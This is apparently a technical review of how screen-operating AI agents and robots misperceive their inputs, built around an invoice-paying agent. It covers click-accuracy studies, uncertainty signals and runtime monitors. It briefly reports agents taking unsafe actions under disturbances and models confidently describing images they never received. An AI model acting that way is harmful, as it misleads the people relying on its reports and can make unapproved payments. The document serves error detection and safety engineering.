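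A score of 93.17% means that about one click in 15 misses. This is far from the one wrong payment in 100,000 invoices that a company might promise in its safety case, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because ScreenSpot-Pro is difficult by design and most misses in an ordinary program land on something harmless. For the invoice agent, the relevant rate is how often a click meant for "Save draft" lands on "Pay now", which no general benchmark measures. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent may recover from a near miss more easily than from a click on an unrelated control. But here the near miss is the more costly error because it can trigger a payment, so the company would have to count near misses separately in its own tests.

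### When the layout changes

Moving a button can make it harder for a model to find, even if the picture is as clear as before. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) pasted icons at 1,600 positions on each high-resolution screenshot and asked models to click them. All five open models with reported results had "blind zones", areas of the screen where accuracy dropped sharply, and these zones differed between models. Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle of the screen, where many programs open dialogs.

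The researchers then shifted real screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro so that targets crossed into a model's blind zone. Accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on average. Shifts that moved a target without crossing the boundary changed accuracy by less than one point, so the location caused most of the drop. If someone resized the invoice agent's window, "Save draft" could move from a place where the model is reliable into a blind zone, and an image-quality check wouldn't detect the problem.

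*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) altered the web pages themselves. It tested three models on the same 390 steps at normal size, at 70% browser zoom, with smaller text, and with different styles and a shuffled button order. Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Accuracy fell much more, by 27 to 56 points, when the instruction identified a button by its position relative to something else, as in "the button above 'Email'", instead of by its name. A developer who tells the invoice agent to click "the button to the left of 'Pay now'" may therefore make the dangerous mistake more likely.

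Changing the page's style hardly affected some averages but changed which clicks succeeded. With these relative instructions, the average accuracy of the model GTA1 changed by only 0.3 points, but 21.5% of its results flipped between right and wrong. A company that compared only the averages before and after a software update would see almost no change, even if clicks on "Save draft" now failed.

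Extra training may help, but the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues trained a model on more examples in its blind zones and raised its ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy to 61.47%, compared with 59.45% with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues tried light retraining on altered pages and found no average improvement. These models are small by current standards, and GPT-6 Astra may have fewer weak spots. A company that buys such a model can test for weak spots by moving the buttons on its own screens and counting how often the model misses them.

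### Stale frames, loading pages and pop-ups

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click, but it measured only ten tasks, so the figure is a rough guide. Su and colleagues also cite delays of about 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones. Either delay is long enough for a page to finish loading and its buttons to move down the screen.

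*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) isolates this problem with a simple game in which an agent must click a moving balloon. A Qwen3.8-27B agent chose the correct position for the picture it had seen, but the balloon moved before the click arrived, and the click missed by 84 pixels. On the invoice form described above, a click 84 pixels too far right would land on "Pay now". Watching the screen continuously does not solve this unless the software can also cancel a click the agent has already chosen, because otherwise the new information can affect only the agent's next decision.

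An agent can also take a screenshot before the page has finished updating. Su and colleagues found that the official scripts for running agents on OSWorld wait anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds after an action before taking the next screenshot. After a short wait, the form may still show the previous invoice's bank account, and the agent will read the number correctly but save it under the wrong supplier. Waiting until the pixels stop changing catches some of these cases, but a page can pause halfway through loading.

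Making agents faster can worsen the problem. NorthCUA lets its model issue several actions in one response, and the software carries them out in order. This saves time when the actions are predictable. But if the first click opens an unexpected dialog, the second may land on that dialog before the model has seen it.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such disturbances affect whole tasks. The study tested seven agents on working copies of websites and phone apps, with and without 42 kinds of disturbance, including overlays, slow rendering and misleading labels. One agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and the others used GPT-5.5. The disturbances reduced every agent's success rate, by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its normal level. The best agent's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. These figures overstate how reliable the agents are, because an agent passed a task if any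 of its three attempts succeeded. In real use, failed attempts can also do harm, since an agent that pays an invoice correctly on the third attempt may already have made two wrong payments.

The disturbances also made the agents less safe. The share of the Claude agent's runs with an unsafe action or outcome rose from 1.4% without disturbances to 21.4% with them. GPT-5.5 judged the runs and disagreed with human raters in nearly 3% of a pilot sample, so the 1.4% figure is too small to trust, but disagreement at that rate cannot explain the 20-point rise.

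Picture quality mattered less than the work on cars would suggest. Timing disturbances reduced success by 35.3%, misleading or contradictory content by 26.7%, unexpected responses to clicks by 23.1%, and changes to the picture by 16.0%. Blurred or washed-out screens had almost no effect on the agents, while incoming calls and notification banners on phones stopped them completely. Only 35 of the 207 tasks ran on phones, so the result for any one phone disturbance rests on few cases. It is also unclear whether the blur was as severe as the interruptions. Still, a monitor that measured only sharpness would have missed the disturbances that reduced success most.

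All of these disturbances occur in ordinary use, but people can also design an image or a page to mislead an agent. Failure rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to such attacks, because an attacker looks for whatever makes the agent fail.

### Misreading a clear picture

Even with a fresh, sharp and complete image, the best models still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For example, models had to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them, and name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

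The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. The lower figure is more relevant for an invoice agent, because the agent reads the same few fields hundreds of times, on invoices that differ only slightly, and the company needs every reading to be right.

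These percentages do not apply directly to invoices. The exam includes only questions that at least one of five older models got wrong at least once in four tries, so it contains more traps than a typical form. It also tests single answers, whereas an agent can notice a mistake and correct it. A more useful finding for designing a fallback is that letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. If the agent has misread an amount, reasoning longer about the same screenshot may not correct the error, and enlarging that part of the screen is probably a better use of the time.

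### Glare, occlusion and motion blur in robots

Robots share more of the car's problems because they also see the world through cameras. Glare from a polished part can hide its real edge or create a false one. The reflection shifts when the camera moves, so a second view from the side often reveals the real edge. A robot with only a fixed camera cannot get that second view and may need a different lamp or a sensor that does not depend on reflected light.

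Occlusion is especially awkward for a robot arm because the arm often blocks the camera's view. A camera above the bench may have a clear view of a cup until the gripper comes down over it, which is when the cup's exact position matters most. The robot then has to rely on its last clear view. If someone nudges the cup in the meantime, the robot is acting on stale information, like an agent clicking on a page that has changed.

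Motion blur depends on speed and exposure time. If an object moves at 0.5 metres per second relative to the camera, a 10-millisecond exposure smears it across 5 millimetres. In dim light the camera may need 40 milliseconds, which increases the smear to 20 millimetres. The robot can slow down to sharpen the picture, but this does not help if the object is moving on its own, for example on a conveyor belt.

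### What carries over from cars

The chain from triggering condition to harm carries over well, as the table shows. So does the practice of restricting what a system may do when its view is poor. The rest of the automotive approach depends on a bounded domain, a physical measure of visibility and, often, a second sensor, all of which many agents lack.

The lane keeping system in UN Regulation 157 does one job on one type of road. A general computer-use agent might handle an invoice and then a medical booking, in programs its developers have never seen. Each program has its own layout and its own dangerous buttons. Developers can't list the hazards of every button in every program, even if they can for a specific one such as "Pay now". A useful domain therefore has to be much narrower than the range of tasks the agent can attempt.

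Visibility also has a simple physical meaning for a car. Engineers can calculate a safe speed from a 20-metre view without knowing what lies beyond it. Screens have no agreed equivalent. An engineer can measure a screenshot's resolution, its age and the size of a button, but no formula derives a safe action from these, and a sharp, current screenshot with large buttons may still contain a misleading label. Robots fall between the two. Engineers can calculate blur and stopping distance for an arm much as they do for a car, but a household robot's tasks may be as open-ended as a screen agent's.

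Screen agents have some advantages over robots. Filling in an invoice form is usually not urgent, so the agent can take another screenshot or ask a clerk without causing an accident. Some screen tasks do have time limits, such as bidding in an auction or using a login that is about to expire. The agent can also enlarge the area around a button, which is far easier than getting a car's camera closer to a distant pedestrian. It can undo many actions, though not a payment that has left the bank.

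The agent may also be able to read the document object model (DOM), the browser's record of every element on a page, with its label and position. Before the agent clicks, software could look up which element lies under the chosen point and stop the click if its label is "Pay now". The DOM then acts as a second sensor that does not depend on how well the model reads pictures. However, such a record is not always available. NorthCUA's web agents receive DOM information with their screenshots, while its desktop agents work from screenshots. Some desktop programs expose a similar record, but a program that runs on a remote machine may send only an image.

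Access to this structure did not reliably protect the agents that Wu and colleagues tested. Several agents that chose elements from it lost more performance under visual disturbances than agents that clicked on positions in a screenshot. The agents differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the structure caused the difference. Wu and colleagues also created their web disturbances by editing the DOM, so an agent reading the DOM received the disturbance too. Using the DOM to check the label of one chosen button is a narrower task than using it to navigate, and could well work better.

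### A sample operational design domain

For the invoice agent, a company could write the domain down as follows. The limits are illustrative.

| Aspect | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Entering invoices, saving drafts, paying approved invoices | Refunds, changes to a supplier's bank details |
| Software | One named accounting program, in the version the company tested | Any other version or program |
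| Display | 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, 100% zoom, maximised window, screenshots at full resolution | Any other size or zoom, shrunk screenshots, remote desktops |
| Invoices | Typed PDFs in English from known suppliers, up to £5,000 | Handwriting, photographs, new suppliers, larger amounts |
| Disturbances | Pop-ups, notifications, slow pages, expired logins | A page that has not loaded after 60 seconds |
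| People | A clerk can answer within 30 minutes | Nights and holidays |

The agent's operating domain should include pop-ups and slow pages, just as a car's should include fog, because excluding them would make the test results look better without making the payments any safer.

Software can check several of these limits exactly by reading the program's version number, the screen resolution and the zoom level before each task, and it can block the task if any of them is wrong. A car cannot directly measure where a fog bank begins. The version number is useful only if it changes whenever the layout does, which is not always true of programs that run in a browser. The company could also compare the form with a stored picture and stop the agent if the buttons have moved.

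The limits on the invoices are harder to enforce, because the agent may have to read an invoice to find out whether it is within the limit. If it misreads £50,000 as £5,000, it will treat the invoice as within the limit, and the limit will not catch the error. The company can avoid this by taking the amount from the text stored in the PDF or from the original purchase order. For a scanned invoice without a purchase order, it would need a person to check the amount.

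## Uncertainty signals taken from the model

When the invoice agent misreads an amount, the model's probabilities may be split between two readings, its answer may change on a second attempt, or its hidden states may resemble those from earlier mistakes. These uncertainty signals differ in how much computation they require and how much access to the model a developer needs.

### Output probability and entropy

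A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Suppose the model reads an amount as 1350, assigning a probability of 1 to every digit except the second, where it assigns 0.6 to 3 and 0.4 to 8.

The mean token probability is *c* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*<sub>t</sub>, where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability of the token the model wrote at step *t*. Here it is (1 + 0.6 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.9, which looks reassuring. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.6, the model's probability for the whole number. When the other digits are certain, one doubtful digit lowers the average only slightly, and the effect shrinks as the answer gets longer. For an amount or an account number,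 the product or the lowest single value is a better warning.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the alternatives:

*H* = −Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> ln *p*<sub>k</sub>

The entropy for the doubtful digit is 0.67 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). It would be zero if one digit had all the probability, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten were equally likely.

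Both signals take almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities, but the developer needs an interface that returns them. The signals also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. For example, a model may split its probability between "£1,350" and "1350 pounds" even when the amount is not in doubt.

### Repeated sampling

Semantic entropy avoids the wording problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing. The developer runs the model *N* times on the same input, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and sorts the answers into groups. If group *g* contains *n*<sub>g</sub> answers, the entropy is −Σ<sub>g</sub> (*n*<sub>g</sub>/*N*) ln (*n*<sub>g</sub>/*N*). Another language model can judge whether two text answers imply each other. Kumar and colleagues grouped clicks by position, using a tolerance of 50 pixels.

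If the invoice agent samples ten clicks, and six land on "Save draft" and four on "Pay now", the entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67 nats. This is the same as the entropy for the doubtful digit, because sampling uses the model's outputs to estimate what token probabilities show directly. The entropy is zero whenever all ten clicks land on the same button, even if that button is "Pay now", and a monitor that relies on this signal will then let the unapproved payment through.

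A zero also does not prove that the model has only one answer. If the model chooses "Pay now" 90% of the time, ten samples will all be "Pay now" in 35% of cases (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and five samples will all be "Pay now" in 59%.

The grouping rule can also hide a disagreement. The two buttons are 16 pixels apart, so a click near the right edge of "Save draft" and one near the left edge of "Pay now" could fall within the 50-pixel tolerance and count as the same answer. If the software can look up the element under each click, it should group the clicks by element rather than by distance.

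Sampling needs only the model's answers, but ten samples take roughly ten times the computation of one. They can run in parallel, which limits the delay. Kumar and colleagues also tested a variant in which they reworded the instruction three ways, or altered the screenshot's colours, noise and compression, and checked whether the clicks stayed close together.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

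Sampling varies the random choices of one fixed model, whereas these two methods vary the model. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train separately from different random starting points. In both cases the developer averages the *M* sets of probabilities into one, *p̄* = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>m</sub> *p*<sub>m</sub>, and computes its entropy. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs leaves the part that comes from disagreement:

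disagreement = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σ<sub>m</sub> *H*(*p*<sub>m</sub>)

Suppose every network gives "Save draft" and "Pay now" a probability of 0.5 each. The averaged prediction and each network's own prediction all have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the disagreement is zero. This points to aleatoric uncertainty, for example from blurred labels. If half the networks instead put all their probability on one button and half on the other, the averaged prediction is the same, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so the disagreement is 0.69 nats, which points to epistemic uncertainty.

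Both methods require access to the model's weights. Dropout multiplies the computation needed to run the model, and a model that did not use dropout in training may perform worse with units switched off. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training as well, which most companies that use large models cannot afford. Neither method is among the 27 that Kumar and colleagues tested on open click models.

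### The spread of sampled clicks

Semantic entropy does not use the fact that clicks have positions. *SafeGround* does. It samples ten clicks, divides the screen into patches 14 pixels wide and joins neighbouring patches with many clicks into regions. Each region gets a score *S* equal to its average density of clicks, and dividing by the total turns the scores into shares *p*. Three measures follow:

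- ambiguity between the two leading regions, 1 − (*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub>)/*S*<sub>1</sub>;
- entropy of the shares, divided by the logarithm of the number of regions so that its maximum is 1;
- lack of concentration, 1 − Σ *p*².

The final score weights the three measures at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the six-to-four split produces two regions with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the measures are 0.67, 0.97 and 0.48, and the final score is 0.62. Dividing by ln 2 raises the entropy from 0.67 to 0.97, so a threshold set for one version would be wrong for the other.

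In *SafeGround*'s tests, increasing the number of samples from five to ten improved the signal, but increasing it to fifteen added little. Even with ten samples, some wrong clicks had scores as low as those of correct ones, so no threshold could separate them.

### Stated confidence

A developer can ask for a confidence estimate in the same prompt as the task or in a second one. This takes a few extra tokens or one more call and works with any model that produces text. In a related method, P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and reads the probability of the token "True", which requires access to token probabilities.

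A model's stated confidence is text it has learned to write, and it need not match the model's token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, using 100 food photographs with four possible labels each. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 image conditions. On clean photographs, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 for detecting errors, compared with 0.92 for token probability. The model got only about one clean photograph wrong, so these two figures are weak evidence on their own, but token probability also did better under most kinds of image damage. A second small model usually gave no confidence figure.

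### Probes and distances in hidden states

A probe is an internal-signal monitor that predicts errors from the model's hidden state, a list *h* of often thousands of numbers. The simplest probe fits a weight to each number and computes

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))).

Kumar and colleagues tested this version and a small three-layer neural network. A probe adds almost no delay, but it may learn a pattern that accompanies errors only in its training examples. If most of the agent's past mistakes happened in one accounting program, the probe may learn to recognise that program.

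Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden state lies from a set of reference examples. These should ideally be the training data, but developers seldom have those, so Kumar and colleagues used held-out clicks that were correct. If *μ* is their average and Σ their covariance, which records how the numbers vary together, the squared distance is

*D*(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*h* − *μ*).

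The covariance scales each deviation relative to how much that number usually varies. If two numbers vary independently, the first usually by 10 and the second by 1, a deviation of 10 adds 1 to the squared distance for the first number and 100 for the second.

This plain distance detected wrong clicks with an AUROC near chance. A relative version, which subtracts the distance to a general background set, scored 0.68 to 0.86. A likely reason is that most differences between screens are unrelated to errors. For example, a program with a dark background may lie far from both sets, and the subtraction cancels that out. The relative distance still measures unfamiliarity rather than error.

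Other monitors of internal signals use the model's attention. One assigns a token a higher risk if the model attended heavily to earlier tokens that had low probability.

### Errors that every sample repeats

The ten clicks on "Pay now" are an example of what *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a self-consistent error. The study counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Among nine text-only models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. So as models improve, sampling may miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

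The researchers tested four types of signal on each kind of error.

| Signal | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.69–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows partly from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. Correct answers sometimes vary, so they can look riskier than these errors. The drop in the other signals is more informative. A probe still caught many self-consistent errors, but it did worse when trained on one set of questions and tested on another.

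The same figures may not hold for images, but stale screenshots are an obvious source of self-consistent errors for agents. All ten samples will correctly locate the button in the old screenshot and so agree on the wrong place to click. Token probabilities and hidden states will also look normal, because the model has read its input correctly.

Different models often make different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore added a probe on a second model's hidden states, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.93. The gain might be smaller if both models receive the same washed-out image.

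### Why a poor view may not produce doubt

An image can lose a detail without showing that anything is missing. If downscaling makes the 8 in 1,850 look exactly like a 3, the model may give 3 a high probability. If glare completely hides a pedestrian, the image can look like an empty road. The model computes its uncertainty from the image it receives, so that uncertainty may be low even when the answer is wrong.

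A model can also use context to fill in text it can't read. If a supplier's previous invoices were all for £1,350, the surrounding text may make that amount likely even when the digits are illegible. All ten samples would then agree mainly because of that text rather than the picture.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case in *Mirage* by asking models about images without supplying them. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. On six visual benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without the images. The study did not test blurred or dark images, and the models are a year old. Still, it shows that a fluent description is no evidence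 that a screenshot reached the model, so an agent's software should itself check for a missing file.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, try to make a probe sensitive to this problem. They run the model twice on each training question, once with the real image and once with a black one, and train the probe to rank the answer based on the real image above the answer based on the black one. The probe can then learn what hidden states look like when the model answers from the text alone.

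*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this probe on photographs taken by blind people. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it separated poor photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.86 without the ranking step. The full probe scored only 0.54 when the difficulty was in matching the question to the image, for example when a question could refer to several objects. An agent faces the same problem when an instruction mentions "the button" and the screen shows three buttons.

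### Does confidence fall as images get worse?

Before vision-language models were common, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured the accuracy and calibration of image and text classifiers under dataset shift, where the test data differ from the training data (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019). Uncertainty estimates became less reliable under shift, so good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on altered ones.

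Early vision-language models had the same weakness. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with noise, blur and compression added at five levels of severity. The models were asked to give a confidence level with their answers. In one case, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. When noise was added to the image, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On the easier questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable.

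The researchers summarised the gap with the expected calibration error. This sorts *n* answers into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (|*B*<sub>m</sub>|/*n*) |acc(*B*<sub>m</sub>) − conf(*B*<sub>m</sub>)|

The error rose with severity, although only slightly for blur and compression on the easier questions. The models sometimes refused to answer when the damage was severe. These refusals are a useful signal of uncertainty, but the figures don't include them.

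Token probability can also fail to reflect a drop in accuracy. When Ferdous cut the brightness of the food photographs to 15% and added noise, the small model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its token probability by only 0.057.

That collapse may be partly an artefact. In Ferdous's follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), the same model scored 0.60 at the same darkness, possibly because the prompt or the scoring of replies differed. The follow-up also tested a model with 7 billion parameters, whose token probability detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.98. Ferdous set a threshold that let this model answer 90% of the clean photographs, then applied it to the darkest ones. The model answered 39 of 100, all correctly, which is the result a monitor should produce. But 39 correct answers are still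 compatible with a true error rate of about 7%.

How a developer compresses the model also affects the uncertainty signal. Storing the small model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, but the AUROC of its token probability fell from 0.95 to 0.80. A developer that compresses its model to save memory therefore has to test the monitor again, even if the agent seems to work as well as before.

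A good result for one model does not carry over to its successors. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the token probability of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at about 0.999 on a standard set of visual questions. A probability that varies so little can rank answers by reliability only if its tiny differences happen to correlate with errors.

The broader evidence is also mixed. Wang and colleagues altered images with noise, blur, occlusion and other edits. In 117 of 168 settings, sampling-based uncertainty rose more often than random variation between samples would explain. But the change in uncertainty was a weak indicator of which answers had become wrong, with a median AUROC of only 0.60 on errors caused by altered images or questions. The level of uncertainty on the altered input did better, at 0.69. An agent can use only the level, because it has no clean copy of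 the input for comparison.

Some of the apparent success came from refusals. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer for 71% of the poor photographs and 3% of the clean ones. Answer length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. After the researchers controlled for length, the best sampling-based score fell to 0.67 for Gemma and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusals are already visible, so a monitor is most useful when the model answers anyway, and these scores added much less in those cases.

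Models are also poor at predicting how degradation will affect their accuracy. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 27 open models and 6 proprietary ones how accurate they would be under various conditions. Most open models predicted too large a drop from blur and occlusion. All 27 predicted too small a drop as the number of objects to count increased, and 22 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. The proprietary models predicted their drops better, but generally no better than an estimate based on how much other models' accuracy fell.

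Token probability was more useful once the models began answering. Averaged over a few questions, it tracked how much accuracy each model lost at lower resolution, while stated confidence reflected little of that loss. A company deciding how far it can shrink the invoice agent's screenshots should therefore run the agent on shrunken invoices rather than ask the model what resolution it needs.

### How training changes calibration

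Developers usually train a model further on human preferences, which rewards answers that people like but does not directly reward probabilities that match how often the model is right. Borszukovszki and colleagues report a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the confidence such models state could be better calibrated than estimates of their underlying probabilities. Ferdous's tests of small models show that this does not always hold. Training a model to reason about images may help. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that vision-language models generally stated their confidence poorly, but that visual reasoning models did notably better.

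Training a model to click can make its stated confidence less informative. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the average AUROC of confidence stated in the same prompt was 0.54 for specialised click models, 0.60 for general open models and 0.68 for proprietary ones. Hidden-state signals varied least between general and specialised models. The models also differed in size and design, so training may not explain the whole gap.

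Kim and Moon trained models to predict their own accuracy. The models learned their overall level of accuracy, even for types of task they had not been trained on. But they picked the harder of two new task types only 48% to 68% of the time, while the harder type could be identified from the average accuracy of other models in at least 94% of cases.

Developers can also correct calibration after training. Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a constant fitted on held-out data. Ferdous fitted a value of 0.5 on clean photographs, where the model was slightly underconfident. This correction raised a confidence of 0.90 to 0.99, which matches the model's accuracy on clean images. In the darkest images, where accuracy was only 0.22, it raised a confidence of 0.87 to 0.98, and the calibration error grew from 0.65 to 0.76. A correction fitted on clean images can therefore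 make a monitor's confidence figures worse in the conditions where the company most needs them.

### What remains through an API

Many companies can access a model only through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a prompt and returns an answer. This determines which signals they can use.

| Signal | Extra work for each action | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability and entropy | Almost none | Token probabilities |
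| Semantic entropy, spread of clicks | Typically 5 to 15 more runs | Answers only |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Several more runs | Weights |
| Deep ensemble | One run per network | Weights of several trained networks |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens or one more call | Answers only |
| P(True) | One more call | Token probabilities |
| Probe, Mahalanobis distance | A small calculation | Hidden states, labelled examples |
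| Attention scores | Storing and processing attention | Attention weights |

When Kumar and colleagues moved from open models to three vendors' APIs, only 8 of their 27 methods remained, all based on repeated answers, altered inputs or stated confidence. The lost methods included the hidden-state probes, which held up best against self-consistent errors in the text-only tests.

Access to token probabilities also differs between vendors and models. The Gemini models that Wang and colleagues tested did not expose them, but two of the six proprietary models in Kim and Moon's study did, apparently GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. A company that builds its monitor on token probabilities should check that they will still be available when the vendor replaces the model, and then measure the monitor's errors again on the new model.

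## Monitors outside the model

An external monitor needs only the image the model received or the action it proposes, so a company can add one to an agent it accesses through an API. The monitor can also raise an alarm when the model is wrong but the model's outputs indicate no uncertainty. The errors it catches depend on whether it examines the image, the operating conditions, a second measurement of the scene or the proposed action.

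### Image-quality and blockage checks

The simplest monitors check the quality of the input image. On a car camera, they detect blur, saturated pixels and patches of the image that don't change while the car moves. For a screen agent, software can confirm that a screenshot reached the model, that it has the expected width and height, and that it is less than, say, a second old. These checks are fast, and engineers can test them by feeding in damaged images.

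Checks on picture quality miss the errors a model makes on a good picture, which may be most of its errors. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studied two small vision-language models that answered questions about an object's colour, material or shape. It used a probe to trace whether the evidence for the right answer was present in each model's layers. In an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, the evidence was present but the model did not use it (the lower bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%). Both models are old, so the shares may differ for a current agent. If a model has already extracted the right information, a sharper picture would probably not have helped, and a quality check has little to detect.

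### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector compares each input with the training data and flags inputs that differ too much. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on ordinary images, so it tends to rebuild those well and strange ones badly. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the value of pixel *i* and *x̂*<sub>i</sub> is the rebuilt value, the novelty score for *n* pixels can be the average squared difference:

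*e* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̂*<sub>i</sub>)²

The alarm fires when *e* exceeds a threshold that the engineers set using ordinary images.

An autoencoder trained on screens from the accounting program would probably rebuild an unfamiliar dialog badly and flag it. It would not react if the agent misread 1,850 as 1,350, because an invoice for either amount looks ordinary. Two networks can also learn different features from the same images, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, so the autoencoder may accurately rebuild an image that the monitored model cannot handle.

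*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler detector, built for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. It computes four properties of each picture: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which here measures how varied the pixels are. The detector rejects a picture if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

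### Monitors of declared operating conditions

These monitors check whether the system is inside its operational design domain, often with data from outside the image. The runway study's monitor uses the aircraft's position and orientation. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side, and within limits on four other measurements. Engineers can verify such rules line by line, and they can do the same for the invoice agent's checks on program version and zoom level.

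A monitor can enforce only the conditions it has data for. The declared domain for the runway network also requires clear daylight without fog, but the dataset had no weather records, so this monitor would accept a foggy picture taken from the right position. It also accepts every picture inside the domain that the network misreads.

Dario and colleagues tested both monitors on 2,212 pictures without added damage, on 20.2% of which the network made an error. They added an internal-signal monitor, which records the range of values in the network's last layer for correct detections and flags values outside it. Their published figures give these rates:

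| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 77% | 20% |
| Novelty | 80% | 19% |
| Internal signal | 80% | 8% |
| All three together | 52% | 39% |

The first two monitors did hardly better than rejecting a fifth of the pictures at random, which would give a miss rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%.

### Why novelty is not error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers have been wrong to test monitors on how well they detect novel inputs. Safety engineers want monitors to catch the model's wrong answers, and an input's novelty is only a proxy for whether the model will get it wrong.

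An image's unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign that a network will misclassify it. When the researchers brightened a set of small photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at the first step and to 37.9% at the third, where it still recognised a washed-out cat. A detector that rejected all the brightened photographs would have discarded many correct answers. Networks can also misclassify familiar images: the same type of network got 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on wrong.

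To measure the second problem, the researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector, using their knowledge of which images came from outside the original dataset. They tested it on 27 sets of unusual images with two network designs. Some sets contained only new kinds of object, which the network was bound to get wrong. Even in tests with these sets, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unusual images were altered photographs or deliberate attacks.

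The 7% figure depends on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 novel ones. A perfect novelty detector then misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or about 6%. With only 100 novel images, it misses 600 of 700, or 86%. An invoice agent that works in one program all day is closer to the second case.

Guérin and colleagues also found that the ranking of six monitors changed when they counted the errors each monitor caught instead of the novel images. They recommend counting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, also counts errors.

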